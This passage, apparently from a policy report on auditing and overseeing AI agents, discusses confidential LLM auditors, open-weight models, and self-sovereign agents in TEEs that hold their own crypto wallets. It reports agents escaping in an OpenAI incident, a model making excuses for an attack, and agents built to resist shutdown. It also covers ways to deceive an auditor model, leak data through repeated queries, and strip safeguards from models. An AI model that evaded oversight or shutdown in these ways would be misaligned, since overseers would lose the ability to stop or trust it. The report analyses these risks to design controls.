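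The research on secret code has the same weakness. *πCreds* (2026), which also proposes audits by a language model in a TEE, acknowledges that attacks on the model could hide flaws or leak the code. Allen and colleagues include code built to deceive the auditor among their open research questions.

Accidental mistakes are easier to measure, and Rowstron's test with the wrong papers suggests a way to do it. Before the real audit, the clinic and the lawyer could run the Auditor on artificial logs, some with a planted leak, and count the leaks it finds and its false alarms.

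### Ten questions to find one patient

Repeated questions are as risky here as with zero-knowledge proofs. Suppose exactly one of the clinic's 1,000 patients takes a certain HIV drug, and an inspector wants to know who. The inspector numbers the patients and asks whether the one who takes the drug is among the first 500. Each answer halves the list, so ten answers are always enough to identify the patient (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

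Rowstron's Auditor can give four answers, so it could reveal the name in even fewer questions. The inspector could divide the patients into quarters and ask the Auditor to say "true" for the first quarter, "false" for the second, "unsure" for the third and "error" for the fourth. If the Auditor complied, five questions would be enough, since 4⁵ is also 1,024.

Rowstron's main defence is the limit on the number of questions. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a company's source code or a 256-bit key, but it could identify eight of a clinic's patients at ten bits each. A lower limit would protect the patients better, but it might also cut off honest audits. In 7 of Rowstron's 21 tests, answering the five broad questions took more than 40 small ones in total.

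The time an answer takes can also reveal information, for instance if the Auditor takes longer when it finds a match. Rowstron suggests giving every answer after the same delay, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. At that rate, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

The best protection is probably to restrict what people may ask as well as how often. Rowstron mentions that the data's owner could approve each question before the Auditor sees it. The clinic could then refuse questions that sort patients into groups and accept the patient's question about her own name.

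### Verdicts in court

Rowstron's Auditor gives a one-word answer and keeps no memory after the session, so a court can't ask it how it reached its opinion or what it overlooked, as it could a human auditor. Its encrypted report is meant to make up for this by recording its reasons and everything it read. Both sides receive a copy, and the clinic can decrypt it in court to show how the Auditor reached its answer. Schnabl and colleagues see a similar use for attested tests, which could let the operator of a self-driving car prove after an accident that the model driving it had passed its audit.

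Both replies mainly help the party under audit defend itself. The patient would need the clinic's cooperation or a court order to read the report. The clinic also learns each answer before the lawyer receives a certificate, which the clinic must sign, so it could refuse to sign if it disliked an answer. The lawyer would notice that the audit had stopped but would have no certificate to show a judge.

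The reasons given in the report also need checking. A model's written explanation doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and AISI's researchers did not simply accept Mythos 5's excuses for its attack. A court could have an expert run the Auditor again on the same files, using their hashes to prove that nobody had changed them. One rerun would settle little, given how many answers changed in Rowstron's tests, but 50 runs that all agreed would provide some evidence. Rowstron also suggests reporting a probability for each possible answer. However, if the Auditor used a commercial model, the provider may have withdrawn that model by the time of the trial.

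For now, a verdict is more useful as a reason to open part of a log than as proof of what the log contains. If the Auditor's verdict is that a message probably identified the patient, a judge could order the clinic to decrypt that one run.

### Choosing the questions

The designs differ in who chooses what to audit. Schnabl and colleagues have an auditor and a regulator agree on the test. Jin and colleagues want researchers and the wider community to establish which guardrails count as good practice, because most users can't judge for themselves. Rowstron lets the Verifier choose the questions, optionally subject to the owner's approval. Requiring approval protects the other patients but also lets the clinic veto an awkward question.

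Imamura warns against letting a developer choose its own audit, since it could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Suppose a flawed agent has a 10 percent chance of passing any one audit. If the developer runs 20 audits and the results are independent, the agent has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, chance of passing at least one. Imamura therefore recommends that whoever relies on the verdict specify the audit in advance.

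The wording of the question matters too. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code and asked whether the code would compile, part of the answer was that Python programs aren't compiled. If the patient asks whether the agent sent her name to anyone else, the Auditor could truthfully answer "false" even though the agent had sent her date of birth and diagnosis. She could instead ask whether a reader of any outgoing message could work out who she is. That would be closer to what she wants to know, but the answer would depend more on the model's judgement.

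A data protection authority could publish a standard list of such questions for clinics and test auditor models on them. Clinics could then no longer veto the listed questions, and inspectors could not add their own.

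## Agents with no provider who can look

A clinic that wants no outside company to read its agent's prompts can run an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on its own computer. No provider then keeps logs for 30 days, scans for misuse or receives a warrant. Some developers go further by giving an agent its own money and running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that even the person who launched it can't read or change it. Rules for providers have little effect on such agents, so any oversight has to come from someone else.

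### A model in the back room

An honest clinic that runs the model locally still has its own log, the supplier and the bank still have their records, and the clinic's legal duties to keep, delete and hand over records stay the same. But the clinic loses the provider as an outside check. If a thief used its agent to attack other companies, perhaps nobody else would notice, and if its log went missing, nobody could supply a second copy.

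*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful act to a user. The developer can't recall the model either, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set more cautious limits before release, while they still control access.

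Some local models are also less private than their owners probably think. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found that anyone on the internet could reach 175,108 computers running models through the popular program Ollama. Nearly half advertised tool calling, so an outsider might be able to make them act as well as write. At least 201 used standard instructions that remove safety limits. The researchers couldn't establish what type of network nearly a fifth of the machines were on. The scan found only exposed machines, so it can't show how many agents run locally or how many people misuse them.

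Criminals look for such machines. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that attackers built an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. If one of those models belonged to the clinic, investigators would trace the attacks to the clinic, and its own log might be the best evidence that it was a victim.

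### Whether strict rules drive people to open models

According to the displacement argument, if a rule makes providers keep and search everything, the people they most want to watch will move to models that nobody watches. Honest customers with confidential data may leave too.

How many would have to leave before such a rule backfired? Suppose providers catch a share p of malicious users without the rule and a share q of those who remain with it, while a share d leaves. The rule catches more people only if

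q(1 − d) > p

If a measure raises the detection rate from 40 to 60 percent, it no longer catches more malicious users once a third of them have left. It might still reduce harm, because those who left may have to use a weaker model. Nobody has published reliable values for the detection rates or the share of malicious users who would leave, so this calculation shows only what researchers would need to measure.

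Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of whether such rules push customers to local models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero data retention, so customers who objected didn't have to switch to an open model. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would see the effect in its revenue and change course. Anthropic did change course, which suggests that customers had some power over it, but doesn't suggest that they had moved to local models.

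Use of open-weight models grew quickly at about the same time. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla data showing that use of the most popular ones rose by more than 90 percent in June 2026. This growth may have causes other than Anthropic's rule. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open models, attributes a significant share of it to cost, as well as to privacy and control. The investor Tunguz also found that demand on OpenRouter jumps when companies release new models.

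Open-weight models produced 69.1 percent of the tokens in Tunguz's comparison of open and closed models on OpenRouter. Companies host these models for OpenRouter and can keep logs like any other provider, so this isn't local use. Open models earn only 4 percent of the world's AI revenue, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report*. Both figures can be true because open models are cheap and OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market.

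Defenders of strict rules can reply that the most capable models remain with providers. In Mozilla's July 2026 report, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents, while the best open model scored 67.9 percent (Carey, *Mozilla Report*). *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that businesses still favour proprietary systems because open ones are harder to deploy, support and govern. The two models that recently broke into AISI's hardened imitation of a company network were both OpenAI's (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

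This reply is less convincing for well-funded attackers. The largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to come mainly from groups that have both. The reply also weakens as open models improve, and many crimes don't require the best model. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

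The evidence so far shows that criminals use models that no provider watches, so a government can't rely on providers' logs alone. An illegal reseller may still lead investigators back to a provider, however. The evidence doesn't show that strict retention has driven many people to local models, since the agency mentioned price, not retention rules.

### Agents that hold their own keys

The clinic can switch off a local agent. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the escaped agents' weights stayed on the company's computers, so someone could still have cut the power, as Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out. A self-sovereign agent is meant to have no owner who can shut it down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one that can work without human oversight, earn and spend its own money, move or copy itself between machines, and adapt to change.

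Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no agent yet had all four. They cited a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Hyperdimensional's essay, written after the July incident, argues that the strongest models may already have the necessary abilities. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers still need to find out which of these threats are realistic.

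Partial versions of such agents exist. The agent software runs in a TEE and keeps the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet there. Whoever has the key controls the money, so if nobody outside the TEE can read the key, only the agent can spend the money.

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) asked people who build such agents why they want them. They interviewed 13 people, mainly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recordings of public talks and panels. They recruited many interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts. Judging by their job descriptions, none of the interviewees was a regulator or an ordinary user.

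Their main motive was distrust of other people. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do," one developer said. Investors in a new cryptocurrency often fear that its founder will sell a large holding and disappear. The founder can't do that if only the agent has the key. Others wanted agents that no company could censor or secretly edit, or that would manage a group's money by published rules. Privacy was also a motive.

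The main problem that Hu and colleagues identify is that a TEE that keeps out a dishonest founder also keeps out an honest one who wants to correct the language model's mistakes. An off switch would help, but it would give a person back the control that the design was supposed to remove. One developer added that it is very difficult to prove that an agent has stopped for good.

For example, the agents on Spore.fun, which runs on Phala's TEE cloud, issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, compete for investors and create new agents. A developer of the project told Hu and colleagues that strangers had filled one agent's Twitter feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. The server does stop running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks.

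That condition measures popularity rather than harm, so an agent that made money by deceiving investors could run indefinitely, while an honest one that nobody wanted would stop. But the developers showed that they could set a shutdown rule in advance without reading the agent's messages.

Many of these agents are also less isolated than the name suggests. A manager in the study observed that the models and much of the logic usually run elsewhere, and that the agents interact with the public on ordinary platforms. If an agent uses a commercial model, the model's provider may therefore still have its prompts.

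### Who answers for the harm

When a clinic's local agent sends the wrong order, the clinic is responsible, much as it would be with a hosted model. A victim might also sue the model's developer, but the developer could reply that it did not know about the clinic's use and that someone may have altered the model.

Suppose the clinic bought its tablets from a self-sovereign agent that takes orders, pays a wholesaler and keeps the difference. The clinic asked for 5 mg tablets, but the agent bought 10 mg tablets. With no supplier to call, the clinic could look for the person who launched the agent, the company whose machine runs it, or the people who hold its tokens, but each might deny having any control over it.

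One developer told Hu and colleagues that because the team keeps its agent running, "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". That reasoning is harder to apply if whoever launched the agent is anonymous or has really given up control, or if the agent's descendants behave very differently from the original.

Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, a little like a company's, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. The researchers also warn that people could use this status to protect themselves from liability. They prefer to combine claims on the agent's money with continuing liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent, especially anyone who left out required safeguards.

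Liability for people is the more important part, because the agent's money may not cover the damage and, as one of Hu and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, nobody can punish software in the way that deters a person. A court could hold someone responsible for deliberately giving up the ability to stop an agent.

### Hosts, payments and tools

Several other parties could limit an agent without reading its prompts or files.

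| Point of control | What it could do without content | Local agent | Agent in a TEE with its own funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Identify the customer, notice unusual purchases of computing power, stop the machine | None, if the deployer owns the machine | Can stop the agent, unless it also runs elsewhere |
| Payment service | Cap, delay or refuse payments | The deployer's bank can do this | Works only where the agent uses a company that can refuse |
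| Tool provider | Require an identifier, limit or withdraw access | Works for outside tools | Works for outside tools |
| Expiry date | End the run at a fixed time | The deployer can remove it | Outsiders can check it in the published code |
| Named guardian | Pause the agent and receive complaints | Usually the deployer | Someone appointed before launch |

The hosting company has the most direct control over an agent in a TEE. It can't read the memory, but it can turn off the machine, however much money the agent has. Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how agents buy computing power. But a host can stop only its own machines, so an agent with copies elsewhere may keep running. Hyperdimensional therefore proposes barring anonymous accounts from large-scale computing. SentinelLABS notes that security teams often have no comparable control over a machine in someone's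 home.

Stopping the machine may also destroy evidence. If the only key to the log and the wallet is inside the TEE, the clinic could be unable to find out what happened or get its money back.

Payments offer another way to control an agent. An agent that pays its own expenses needs enough expected income to cover them, so cutting off its customers or raising those expenses can eventually stop it. Qu and colleagues propose freezing a harmful agent's funds, but note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself. A freeze therefore depends on companies that issue, exchange or accept the currency. Many blockchains give auditors a public record of every payment, which a bank doesn't. The record shows that the broker agent paid a wholesaler, but not what it ordered, and may not reveal who is behind either address.

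Tool providers may have more power than developers of these agents would like. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that most agents still fail without data feeds or access to outside services. A medicines wholesaler could refuse orders from any agent without a responsible person behind it. The wholesaler would need to know which agent it is dealing with. Hyperdimensional proposes permanent identifiers that companies could use to block agents that commit crimes.

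The loss of privacy would be considerable, because the essay says that human users would need unique identifiers too. It calls for preserving anonymous speech and requiring identification mainly for riskier activities, such as ordering synthetic DNA. It also opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents, arguing that this would push them out of lawful work and into crime. That argument assumes that the agents would keep running after a ban. A ban could still deter businesses from launching them, but Qu and colleagues warn that it probably wouldn't deter people who act anonymously or for ideological reasons.

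### Conditions fixed before launch

An expiry date avoids some of these problems because nobody has to detect wrongdoing first. The developer could write it into the agent's published code, and a host could use remote attestation to check the code, without seeing the agent's data, before letting the agent run. A host could refuse any sealed agent without such a limit, or require a new approval every three months. This wouldn't undo past harm, and another host might not set the same condition.

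A named guardian could act sooner. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet and a large following on Twitter, became wealthy enough that its creator, Andy Ayrey, considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. People harmed by the agent would then have had someone to contact and possibly sue.

Hu and colleagues argue that an off switch defeats the purpose of removing human control, but the power to pause an agent need not include the power to spend its money, edit its instructions or read its log. One of the main fears in the interviews was that a founder would run away with the investors' funds, and a founder who could only pause the agent couldn't do that. The founder could still use that power for blackmail or censorship, so the developer could require several guardians to agree to a pause, much as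 several people can share a decryption key.

Two pharmacists and a consumer group might hold this power over the agent that sold the clinic its tablets. If the clinic showed any two of the three its request for 5 mg tablets and the box of 10 mg tablets it received, they could stop further sales that afternoon without seeing any other customer's orders.
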